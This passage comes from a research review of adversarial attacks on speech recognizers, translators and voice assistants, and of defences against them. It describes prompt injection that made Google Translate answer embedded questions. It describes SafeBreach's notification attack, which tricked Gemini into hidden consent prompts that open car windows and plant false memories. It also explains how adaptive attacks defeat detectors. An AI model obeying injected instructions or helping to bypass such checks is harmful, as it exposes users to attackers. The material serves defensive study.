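| Task switch in JSON | 13% | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| Task switch in JSON with example | 22% | 10% | 14% | 6% |

Miceli-Barone and Sun describe the commercial translators as strikingly robust. The results for the direct instruction support this, but in the plain task-switch format those translators answered the questions about as often as the tuned language models did. Some of these "answers" may be errors by the judge, which found answers even without an attack. The other entries also include networks trained only to translate, which shouldn't be able to answer questions.

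The new test also complicates the earlier conclusion about English. For two language pairs that don't involve English, the researchers could write the attack in English or the source language. With the direct instruction, general language models answered 23 percentage points less often when the attack was in English. Commercial translators did worse with English attacks in several formats, often because their output was in the wrong language. Systems that translated ordinary text better tended to resist the attacks better, but translation quality accounted for only about 14% of the variation.

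### Google Translate in early 2026

The 2024 results for commercial translators may no longer apply, because companies have since changed their models. In February 2026, people reported that Google Translate sometimes answered questions in the text it was meant to translate. The most detailed account is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026). It credits the discovery to a Tumblr user called Argumate, who had entered a question in Chinese followed by an English request to answer it in parentheses. Google Translate translated a question about whether it was conscious and added "(Yes)". The post also describes reproducing the behaviour on 7 February.

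Whether Google Translate followed instructions in the text instead of translating them depended on the settings. One comment on the LessWrong post reports that this happened only with automatic language detection, and another mentions a menu for an "Advanced" mode. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) found that switching to the "Classic" mode avoided the behaviour. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* attributes it to Google's move to its Gemini models in late 2025.

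The "yes" shows only that the model followed an instruction in the source text, and is no evidence that the translator is conscious. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the attack works. The people who tried it typed the instruction themselves. The attack would be more serious if someone else had put the instruction in a letter or web page that the user needed translated.

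### Saying "yes" to a question the user missed

Gemini's voice assistant can read out a phone's notifications, so anyone who can send the user a message can put text into the model's input. *Gemini’s Secret Affair*, published by the security company SafeBreach on 3 June 2026, describes how such messages could make the assistant control devices in the user's home.

SafeBreach had previously attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, which could also let an attacker delete calendar events, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. The invitations contained a hidden instruction for Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then act. Google blocked this method, and in the new tests Gemini refused every time. But Gemini would still open a window if it first asked whether to do so and the user said "yes". SafeBreach concluded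 that Google's check for user consent was probably based on the assistant's last output and the user's reply.

The new attack therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user would miss. In one version, Gemini asked in Chinese whether to open the window, then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who didn't know Chinese might take the first question for a glitch and say "yes" to the second. In another version, the question about the window was the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not speak. Gemini then apologized aloud for an error and asked whether the user was still there. A driver would hear only the spoken question, and answering "yes" would open the window.

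SafeBreach also used the method to save false information in Gemini's long-term memory and to schedule a daily reading of the user's messages. In another demonstration, the phone joined a Zoom call and streamed video, though the researchers had changed the test phone's settings so that a trusted web address led to their own server. Even without any approval, a message could make Gemini read out false text as if one of the user's real contacts had sent it.

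Voxtral-Mini tends to ask for confirmation, which made the audio attacks on it less successful, but confirmation protects users only if they know what they are approving. SafeBreach demonstrated its attacks in videos and gave no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably they worked or how many users would have said "yes".

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which looks for suspicious text, had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the fix on its own servers, so users didn't need to update the app, and that there was no evidence anyone had used the technique in a real attack. After the fix, one model still processes both the user's requests and strangers' messages.

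Google scanned an archive of public web pages for hidden instructions and found mostly simple experiments and pranks, but the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out the major social media sites, and the scan couldn't detect instructions in private messages like those SafeBreach used.

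## Defences and how they hold up against attackers who know them

Google's classifier stopped the messages that SafeBreach had designed for Gemini, but those messages had got around an earlier fix. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Many defences look much weaker against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a series of published defences, mostly for image classifiers. One had reportedly kept a classifier 57% accurate under attack, but a better attack with perturbations of the same size reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

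### Detecting recordings that are easily disturbed

Carlini and Wagner's attack shrinks the perturbation until it barely works. The recognizer then scores the target text only slightly above other transcriptions, so a small change to the audio can alter the result. Transcriptions of normal speech are usually more stable, probably because recognizers are trained on many voices and microphones.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects attacks by transcribing a recording twice, once as received and once after altering it. It raises an alarm if the number of letters that differ between the transcripts, relative to their length, exceeds a set threshold. In one example, an attacked recording was transcribed as "hey google" before resampling and "this is no place for you" afterwards, which is what the speaker had said.

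Three of the alterations are simple: rounding each sample to one of 64 levels, resampling at a lower rate, and turning down the lowest and highest frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. One reduces the sound to its strengths in 80 mel bands and then reconstructs a waveform, which means inventing the phase. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), treats each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it plus a remainder:

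x(n) = a₁ · x(n−1) + … + a₂₀ · x(n−20) + e(n)

The weights describe the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract, and e(n) stands for the sound that enters it from the vocal cords. WaveGuard keeps the weights and replaces e(n) with random noise.

Hussain and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of attacked and normal recordings. It was right 95% to 100% of the time against targeted attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Qin and colleagues, depending on the alteration, and 83% to 92% of the time against a universal perturbation that only causes errors. Such a perturbation garbles the transcript without replacing it with a completely different phrase, so the two transcripts differ less.

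An adaptive attacker has to make both transcripts match the target. If g is the alteration and ℓ the recognizer's loss, the attacker minimises

ℓ(x + δ, target) + ℓ(g(x + δ), target)

while keeping δ small. Rounding blocks the gradient, as audio tokens do in a language model. The attacker can get around this by applying the real rounding but calculating the gradient as if it had left the sound unchanged. The table shows the results on DeepSpeech, where a detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

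| Alteration | Largest change to a sample | Loudness relative to recording | Altered version gives target | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 81 units | −45 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 72% | 50% |
| Rounding | 215 | −37 dB | 81% | 50% |
| Resampling | 342 | −33 dB | 78% | 50% |
| LPC, quieter attack | 500 | −29 dB | 0% | 86% |
| Mel bands, quieter attack | 500 | −29 dB | 0% | 95.5% |
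| LPC, louder attack | 2,167 | −17 dB | 73% | 50% |
| Mel bands, louder attack | 2,461 | −15 dB | 31% | 50% |

Filtering barely hindered the attacker. But to beat the two methods that rebuild the speech, the attacker needed a perturbation more than 25 times as large as the one that fools an undefended recognizer. A perturbation remains after rebuilding only if it changes the strengths of the frequency bands or the resonances, which also carry the words that people hear.

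The detection rates against the quieter attacks are hard to interpret because many of the recordings that the detector caught would have failed anyway. With changes capped at 500 units, the attack produced the target on the unaltered recording in only 34% of cases for mel bands and 43% for LPC. Hussain and colleagues also infer what people would hear from the decibel figures, which are an unreliable guide.

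Detectors that distort the sound depend on the attack being fragile, but attackers have good reasons to make their attacks sturdier even when they expect no detector. AudioHijack's recordings had to work with many different requests, and these detectors did little better than chance at spotting them.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a test that doesn't alter the audio. It transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For normal speech, the two nearly agree. One attacked recording was transcribed in full as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half alone was transcribed as "he goes cancer".

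DeepSpeech processes a recording in both directions, so later sounds can influence earlier letters. An attack that isn't designed to pass the detector's test can rely on this influence, which the detector removes by cutting the recording.

Yang and colleagues measured an area under the curve of about 0.93 for the detector on two collections of speech. This means that it rated a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random normal one about 93% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The detector also caught all the *CommanderSong* recordings they tried.

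Yang and colleagues then attacked their own detector. When the detector cut at the halfway point, as the attacker had prepared for, the area fell to 0.61. When it cut at two thirds instead, the area was 0.96. They concluded that choosing the cut at random would resist attackers who knew about the test.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gave a reason to doubt this. The earlier attack had no limit on noise, so it should always have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the original. Its frequent failures were therefore probably due to a flaw in the attack, not the strength of the defence. The paper's new attack was designed to handle cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters at once, which also covered the points in between. It produced the target and passed the detector every time. The median largest change to a sample rose only from 41 units to 46.

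How well rounding works also depends on the attacker's skill. Yang and colleagues beat rounding to 256 levels, but their perturbations on Common Voice recordings averaged −9.5 dB, about a third of the speech's peak. Hussain and colleagues beat coarser rounding on recordings from the same collection with perturbations of −37 dB, more than 20 times smaller.

Attackers can prepare for small disturbances on newer recognizers too, as Pizarro and colleagues did for changes in Whisper's numerical precision.

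### Forcing the attack to be audible

Eisenhofer and colleagues assume that an attacker with full knowledge will always find an attack that works. Their system, Dompteur, tries to make such attacks audible to people. It removes masked sound and retrains the recognizer on the rest. It can also remove sound up to a chosen margin above the hearing threshold, and it discards everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz.

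With a margin of zero, the filter removes only sound that the hearing model classifies as inaudible. A larger margin also removes some audible sound. If the threshold at some frequency is 59 dB, a 12 dB margin removes everything up to 71 dB.

Retraining kept the loss of accuracy fairly small. Kaldi's word error rate was 5.90% before any changes, 5.55% with only the frequency limits, 6.10% with the hearing filter as well, and 7.83% with a 14 dB margin.

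The adaptive attack included both filters in its gradient calculation. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried to get 50 five-second recordings transcribed as the same short phrase, and kept the least noisy successful version of each. The signal-to-noise ratios below are averages over short segments of the successful recordings.

| Recognizer | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
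| Dompteur, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 9 dB margin | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline claim is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise. This figure is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded. Removing just the inaudible sound forced attackers to add only about 5 dB more. Most of the protection therefore comes from removing sound that people can hear, which is also what reduces accuracy.

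Attacks are easier to hide in music than in speech. With a 6 dB margin, 45 of 50 attacks hidden in music succeeded, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that music varies more in loudness, which raises the ratio, and that the noise itself was about as strong as in speech.

In the listening test, 355 people rated each attacked recording against the original on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave clearly lower ratings to attacks on Dompteur than to masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi. People can therefore hear the difference when they have the original for comparison, but they might blame the loudspeaker rather than suspect an attack, as many did with *CommanderSong*.

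### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different strong random noise added, and takes a vote on the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the noisy copies of the original and the attacked recording are nearly indistinguishable, so the vote should be the same for both.

For a classifier, this gives a mathematical guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the winning answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether such guarantees make a model secure, gives the radius within which no added perturbation can change the result as

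r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice, the defender uses cautious estimates of both probabilities. If these estimates are 90% and 10%, r is 1.28σ.

The radius applies to the total change across the recording, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each sample. If the noise has a standard deviation of 328 units and the recording lasts two seconds, or 32,000 samples, the radius is about 420 units. Spread evenly, that allows a change of only 420/√32,000, or about 2.3 units, per sample.

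Transcripts create a further problem because voting works only if some answers repeat. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy versions of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they aligned the transcripts in time and voted on each word (*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, 2021). For example, this method recovers "turn off the light" from "turn of the light", "turn off a light" and "burn off the light", none of which is correct.

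The recognizer was also trained on noisy speech. The table gives word error rates on unattacked speech for DeepSpeech2, a CTC recognizer, at two noise levels.

| Method | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27% | 63% |
| Vote on whole sentences, 100 versions | 27% | 69% |
| Vote on words, 16 versions | 20% | 50% |
| Training with noise | 11% | 16% |
| Training with noise and vote on words | 9% | 12% |

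Without any added noise, the rate was 9.7%, so the combined method barely reduced accuracy at the lower noise level. But it requires transcribing every recording 16 times.

Olivier and Raj tested adaptive attacks that averaged the gradient over 16 noisy versions at each step. These attacks needed perturbations ten times larger than before to get even part of the target sentence into the transcript. Against attacks that only aim to cause errors, the defence improved the word error rate by 30% to 50% at equal noise. These results are experimental evidence, not a proof, because the formula above assumes a vote on complete answers.

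A guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside its radius. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) adds that a guarantee holds only for the form of input the defender adds noise to, so one for acoustic features doesn't apply to waveforms. An artificial echo changes nearly every sample and would usually fall far outside the radius. Smoothing wouldn't stop an ultrasonic command either, because the recognizer receives it as an ordinary spoken command, which smoothing would help it transcribe correctly.

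### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Olivier and Raj explain that this was difficult for speech because strong attacks take so long to compute, and that an earlier attempt used a weaker attack.

In a recent comparison, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) defended a speech agent similar to Moshi, a model that listens and talks at the same time. The attacker knew the model and the defence, kept the perturbation below the masking threshold, and tried to force a chosen response.

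The defence PALS targets the step where the agent converts sound into audio tokens. During training, it adds noise just before the model picks the nearest codebook entry, with more noise in the directions where normal sounds vary most. It also adds noise to the recording, shaped like the masking threshold. The model learns to respond the same way with and without the noise, then runs normally once deployed.

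| Defence | Forced responses | Forced responses, over the air | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 46.3% | 7.4% |
| Software that cleans up speech | 53.7% | 18.9% | 7.9% |
| Training with ordinary noise | 41.5% | 21.7% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing of the input | 28.9% | 15.2% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| PALS | 8.3% | 4.7% | 7.7% |

Adversarial training made training take 3.4 times as long, while PALS made it take 1.4 times as long. However, PALS trains on noise with the same shape as the limit on the attacker, so its advantage could shrink against attackers who accept audible noise. The figures also come from the team that developed PALS. Given how other defences fared when outsiders attacked them, the 8.3% needs independent confirmation.

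A separate version of PALS offers a guarantee against perturbations within a certain radius, but it needs 1,000 noisy runs for each decision. Even if all 1,000 agree, the defender can be confident only that the answer's true probability is above 99.3%, which limits the radius to 0.616 on the scale of the model's internal vectors. Perturbations of that size are about 26 dB below the masking threshold and have one twentieth of the amplitude of the attacks in the table. At a radius of 0.5, the guarantee covered 47% of decisions. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe it as a floor and not as protection against strong attacks.

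### Limiting what a command can do

Designers can also assume that a device will sometimes misunderstand, and restrict what it does as a result. These restrictions apply regardless of how the attacker made the sound, but each depends on who is speaking or on what the user notices.

Checking the speaker's voice should stop most commands in a stranger's voice. But the iPhone in the 2017 ultrasound tests woke for many other voices and did not check the commands that followed, and a distorted recording of the user can also pass. The check can't help when the user makes a real request about a doctored recording, as in AudioHijack, because the request is in the user's own voice.

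A check for a live speaker is meant to distinguish a person in the room from a loudspeaker or an electronic signal. In principle, this one test would stop commands hidden in songs, ultrasound and laser light. It would be useless for a recording that the user has asked the assistant to process, which isn't supposed to be live. The closest experiment is the same-speaker check in *Piggybacking on Perception*.

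Asking the user to confirm a command gives them a chance to refuse it, although SafeBreach got around this by hiding the question. Spoken confirmation is also weak because an attacker who can send an inaudible command can probably send an inaudible "yes". Confirmation on the screen or by fingerprint would force the attacker to defeat something other than the microphone.

Restricting an assistant's permissions limits the damage even if every other defence fails. The language models that received Krčo's poisoned transcripts could transfer money only because the simulated bank gave them a payment tool. Li and colleagues argue that agents with memory and tools have the broadest attack surface, because an error in perception can spread to everything the agent controls. But an assistant with fewer permissions is less useful, and restricting permissions does not protect users of a translator or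 captioning service, where the false text itself does the harm.

Evidence about what assistants do by default is patchy. The iPhone result is nine years old, and the tests in which Gemini asked for consent before opening a window date from 2025, so neither shows how a new phone or speaker is set up in late 2026.

The table lists the combinations of defence and attack for which there are test results.

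| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WaveGuard, simple alterations | Small targeted changes | 95–100% accuracy, but 50% after the attacker adapted |
| WaveGuard, simple alterations | Universal perturbation | 86–88% accuracy |
| WaveGuard, rebuilt speech | Small targeted changes | 100% accuracy, 86–95.5% against quieter adaptive attacks and 50% against the loudest |
| WaveGuard, rebuilt speech | Universal perturbation | 83–92% accuracy |
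| Half compared with whole | Small targeted changes | Area under the curve about 0.93, but adaptive attacks always passed |
| Half compared with whole | Commands in songs | Caught every recording tested |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | Small targeted changes | 2 of 50 adaptive attacks succeeded, with very loud noise |
| Noise and vote on words | Small targeted changes | Adaptive attacks needed perturbations ten times larger |
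| Adversarial training | Forced responses from a speech agent | Attack success fell from 91.7% to 19.4% |
| PALS | Forced responses from a speech agent | Attack success fell from 91.7% to 8.3% |
| Attention-based detector | AudioHijack | Caught 93%, but 69% after the attacker adapted |
| Same-speaker check | Commands spoken over the user | Caught up to 96% |
| Owner's voice needed to wake phone | Ultrasound | 35 of 89 other synthetic voices woke it |
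| Spoken confirmation | Instructions in notifications | Bypassed in demonstrations, with no success rate |

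## What the attacks show about human and machine perception

In every attack on speech and text described so far, a person and a machine get different results from what looks or sounds like the same input. Some of these attacks support the conclusion, which researchers often draw, that the two perceive differently, but in others the machine received something that the person didn't.

### Four different gaps

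Imagining a person who receives exactly the same input as the model can help separate these cases. If the person and the model would then agree, the attack provides little evidence about how the model perceives.

People can't hear an ultrasonic command, but the microphone turns it into an ordinary spoken command that anyone who played back the signal would understand. The same is true of commands sent by laser. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) regard attacks outside the range of hearing as evidence of a superficial difference between people and recognizers, not of a difference in how they process speech.

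Most attacks that hide characters in text work because the person and the translation model receive different text. When reordering marks change an account number, a person who read the stored characters in order would get the same wrong number as the model. Invisible characters are harder to explain this way. A person who saw a small mark between "fat" and "her" would probably still read "father", whereas the model wrote about body fat. The display hid the change, but the model made the error because it depends on exact tokens.

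People and speech recognizers interpret distorted commands and very small perturbations differently even though they receive the same sound. A recognizer that accepts a distorted command is insensitive to something that matters to people. Recognizers can also be sensitive to something people ignore, as when a faint perturbation makes them mistranscribe clear speech.

| Gap | Example | Evidence about the model's perception |
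|---|---|---|
| Only the hardware registers the sound | Ultrasound, laser light | Almost none |
| People hear the sound but don't understand it | Distorted commands | Yes, but the size of the gap depends on the listening test |
| The change is too small to notice | Altered recordings of speech | Yes |
| The text on screen differs from the stored text | Reordering marks, invisible characters | Little, except where tokens matter |

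### Retesting the hidden commands

The 2016 claim that people couldn't understand hidden commands was based mainly on asking listeners to transcribe them. Lepori and Firestone argue that transcription is a poor test of what people perceive, because someone can recognize a sound as speech, or understand part of it, without being able to transcribe it. They used the 2016 white-box method to make new clips aimed at the Sphinx recognizer, then gave listeners easier tasks.

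The researchers also checked that the new clips were as hard to transcribe as the old ones. Listeners who could play each clip once transcribed 0.6% of the distorted clips correctly, compared with 97% of the clear ones. Another group, who could replay the clips, transcribed none of the distorted ones correctly.

For each of the five main experiments, the researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who failed checks of their attention or sound equipment. Every task offered two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

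| Task | People counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains English, when one is the other played backwards | 56 | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains English | 83 | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 70 | 67.6% |
| Choose the missing word, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 77 | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 80 | 64.6% |

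The tasks with reversed clips don't require listeners to understand any words, because natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and reversing a clip changes that. The tasks do show that listeners could hear a difference between hidden speech and closely matched noise. With the five original clips from 2016, listeners chose correctly 68.9% of the time.

The missing-word tasks require some understanding, but not necessarily of the whole phrase. A listener choosing between "milk" and "medicine" to complete "It is no use crying over spilled", for example, could answer correctly after hearing only "crying". Lepori and Firestone also used the 20 phrases that listeners had most accurately identified as speech in the previous experiment, so the results may not apply to hidden commands in general.

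Listeners were meant to need every word to solve the sums. But someone who caught only "minus" could still make a good guess. With single digits, only 9 − 0 gives 9, while several subtractions give 4, so 4 is the more likely answer. The researchers therefore looked separately at the trials in which such a guess would be wrong, and listeners still chose correctly in 67.8% of them.

These results show that people extract more from the clips than transcription had suggested, but the amount is modest. If a listener knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

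k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 64.6% gives a k of about 0.29, so the result for sums is what we would expect if people solved about three in ten and guessed the rest. This is only a rough guide, because partial understanding could produce the same score.

Listeners in the experiments also had help that a victim wouldn't have. They were told that a robot had hidden English messages or sums in the clips. Someone who hears a strange noise at home has no reason to listen for words, and may not realize it is an attack.

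### Hearing what you expect

A garbled command often becomes clear once the listener knows its words. This priming effect also occurs with sine-wave speech, in which a few pure tones replace a voice and track its main bands of energy. It can sound like whistling to someone who doesn't expect speech. Remez, Rubin and colleagues used it in 1981 to show that people can understand a sentence without the usual cues of a human voice.

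Priming could have affected the missing-word task, since seeing "medicine" on the screen might make someone think of "laughter is the best medicine" and then hear it. So Lepori and Firestone repeated the experiment with the options hidden until the clip had ended. In trials where people played the clip only once, they still chose correctly 69.8% of the time, so hints from the options can't explain the result.

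Whether a sound is intelligible therefore depends partly on what the listener expects. A recognizer such as Sphinx is built to find the words in its dictionary that best fit the sound, whereas a person can decide that the sound is only noise. Choosing between two answers puts the person closer to the recognizer's position, which may be one reason the gap shrinks.

A gap between human and machine perception remains, though. The method produces sounds that Sphinx transcribes correctly when it receives them as files, but people could transcribe almost none of them. Sphinx is also an old statistical system. Lepori and Firestone think this makes the overlap with human hearing more impressive, but it also means their results provide little evidence about current neural networks.

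Listeners often notice the noise that very small perturbations add to a recording, but the results do not show that people can understand the hidden commands. In the masking study by Schönherr and colleagues, listeners recognized no speech in the added noise.

### Noise that a network treats as speech

Carlini and colleagues designed the 2016 commands to be hard for people to understand, for example by shortening the phonemes. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used a method that doesn't favour such sounds. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a perceiver can't tell apart. A mixture of red and green light on a screen, for example, can look the same as pure yellow light. A model metamer is the equivalent for a neural network, a sound that produces nearly the same activity inside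 it as another sound.

To make one, the researchers record the network's activity a(x) at some stage of processing for a real speech clip x. They then start from white noise, x′, and use gradients to adjust it until the difference

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖

is very small. Each later stage works only on the output of the one before, so if two sounds match closely at one stage, they also match at every later stage. The network then identifies the same word in both.

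Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty listeners did the same task, choosing from 793 words. The later the network stage the researchers matched, the less recognizable the metamers were to people, and those from the last stages sounded like noise.

Both networks begin with a fixed simulation of the inner ear. Their difference from human hearing increased in the later, learned stages, so it can't come only from a crude first step, such as discarding the phase, which makes reversed commands possible.

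The researchers then played each network's metamers to the other auditory networks they had trained. These networks also failed to recognize many of the metamers that people couldn't, and across 144 sets, people's recognition correlated strongly with that of other networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that matter to people and to other networks. The metamers from one standard auditory network transferred better than those from a comparable image network, perhaps because all the auditory networks shared the same simulated ear.

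People might also have individual quirks of this kind, but nobody can test this directly because making a metamer requires full access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network's design or training greatly reduced its quirks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have none.

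Adversarial training was one of the changes that made the metamers easier for people to recognize, and it helped more when the researchers perturbed the output of the simulated ear instead of the waveform. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. But among the adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not have clearly more recognizable metamers. A network can therefore become less sensitive to tiny changes and still classify noise as speech.

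### Scrambled words

People can read many words whose inner letters are out of order. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) shows that the same scrambling badly degraded the output of three translation systems that build words from letters or fragments. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from Czech to English.

| Change to the source text | charCNN | char2char | Nematus |
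|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Two neighbouring inner letters swapped | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Inner letters shuffled | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| All letters shuffled | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| One letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard | 7.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Real spelling mistakes | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.9 |

Belinkov and Bisk gave a German speaker a scrambled version of a popular text about reading scrambled words. The speaker hadn't seen the text before but translated it correctly. Nematus mostly copied the scrambled German, and charCNN produced a sentence about crude oil and recycling. This comparison covers only one person and one sentence, and the scrambling left each word's first and last letters in place. There is no human score for the harder changes in the table.

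The failures came partly from how the systems represented words. Belinkov and Bisk built another translator that averages the embeddings of a word's letters, which gives "noise" and "iones" the same representation. Its French score was 34.3 on scrambled text, not far below charCNN's 42.5 on normal text. But it scored only 4.3 when each word had a keyboard error, because a wrong letter changes the average.

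Ignoring letter order also makes "form" and "from" identical. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) suggests that this rarely matters in English because few words become identical this way, and those that do tend to appear in different contexts. When Sperduti trained versions of the language model BERT on scrambled text, their performance fell less than expected.

Training on text with errors also helped. Belinkov and Bisk found that charCNN could learn to handle several kinds of errors at once if its training data contained all of them. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a transformer trained on artificial errors was better at translating texts full of real misspellings.

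Newer language models can do much more without special training. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the letters of every word in 418 sentences from recent news and asked models to restore the sentences. GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits needed to recover the originals by 95%. Cao and colleagues expect many people to find the shuffled text very hard to read.

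GPT-4 could also use the scrambled text. When it answered questions about the news, fully scrambled passages helped it 87.8% as much as readable ones did, measured against passages of random letters. On mathematical word problems, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but lowered the weaker GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

Cao and colleagues did not test translation, and they couldn't determine why GPT-4 did so well. They suggest that it may have learned from text with many errors, or that the ability appears as models grow. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites a later test in which several other language models also handled scrambled words well. The 2017 failures were therefore a weakness of those translators, not a permanent difference between people and machines.

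### Spoken claims about sounds that aren't there

Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, tested whether a false statement can make large audio-language models describe sounds that a recording doesn't contain. For recordings of music and everyday scenes, they chose absent sounds that would fit each one, such as a dog barking in an outdoor scene. One version of the attack put the false claim in the user's written question. The other added a synthetic voice at the start of the recording, saying, for example, that it had definitely heard a dog.

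Qwen2.5-Omni accepted the absent sound in 28.32% of cases with text and 94.57% with speech, but these figures come from different questions. In text, the user asked directly whether the sound was present, while in speech the user asked for a description of everything in the recording. The table also includes questions in which the user assumed the sound was present, such as how many times the dog barked.

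| Model | Text, asks whether it is present | Text, takes it for granted | Speech, asks for a description | Speech, takes it for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28.3% | 79.2% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 71.1% | 38.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 64.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% | 95.9% |

Among the questions worded as if the sound were present, adding the spoken claim raised Qwen's rate by about 18 percentage points, compared with the headline difference of 66. For absent sounds that didn't fit the scene, adding the claim lowered the rate for both Qwen and GPT-4 Audio. The wording of the question therefore explains much of the headline difference. A language model judged the answers and agreed with people on 92.4% of a sample of 200.

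Qwen also gave less attention to the sound when the question contained a false assumption, which suggests that it relied on the words at the expense of the recording. Further training on examples of such questions lowered its rate from 79.2% to 40.2% for text, but only from 96.7% to 86.6% when the recording also contained a false claim.

Seth and colleagues found that these models are unreliable at reporting what is in a recording, but they did not test people, so their results don't show how much worse the models are than people. Priming shows that words can change what people hear in an ambiguous sound. Someone who has just heard a friend mention a dog might also report faint barking in a noisy recording.

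### Real patterns or accidents of training

Models may be sensitive to small changes because they rely on real patterns that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues argued this for image classifiers in 2019. They altered photographs so that a classifier gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those labels. The labels would have looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier worked fairly well on normal photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real examples of each category.

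The other explanation is that training leaves a model's behaviour poorly constrained on inputs unlike the training data, just as two curves can pass through the same ten points and differ widely between those points. Real speech covers only a tiny part of all possible recordings, and on the rest a recognizer's output may depend on arbitrary factors such as its initial parameters.

The explanations lead to different predictions about whether an attack on one model will work on another. If attacks exploit patterns in the data, they should often transfer, because models trained on similar data should learn the same patterns. If attacks exploit accidents of a particular model's training, they should rarely transfer, even between separately trained models of the same design.

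Attacks often transfer between image classifiers, which supports the first prediction, and the 2020 survey of speech attacks found almost no transfer, which supports the second. But most of those speech attacks tried to make the recognizer output a complete sentence, and two recognizers could share a pattern that is too weak for an attack built for one to produce the whole sentence in the other.

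Attacks that only cause errors are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. Such perturbations transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT but hardly affected Whisper. Other error-causing attacks transferred between sizes of Whisper, but sounds that mute Whisper did not. Models with similar training seem to share some weaknesses but not others.

The Dompteur experiments give some support to the idea that speech recognizers use real patterns that people cannot hear. An ordinary Kaldi recognizer made more errors when inaudible sound was removed from the audio, but retraining it without that sound removed most of the difference, so it had apparently been using inaudible detail that it did not need.

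Metamers are better explained as accidents. If a noise-like sound contained the patterns that networks generally use to identify a word, other networks trained on the same task should recognize the word too, but they often don't. Each explanation is probably right for some attacks, and the results for targeted attacks on speech tend to support accidents.

### Whether larger models have narrowed the gap

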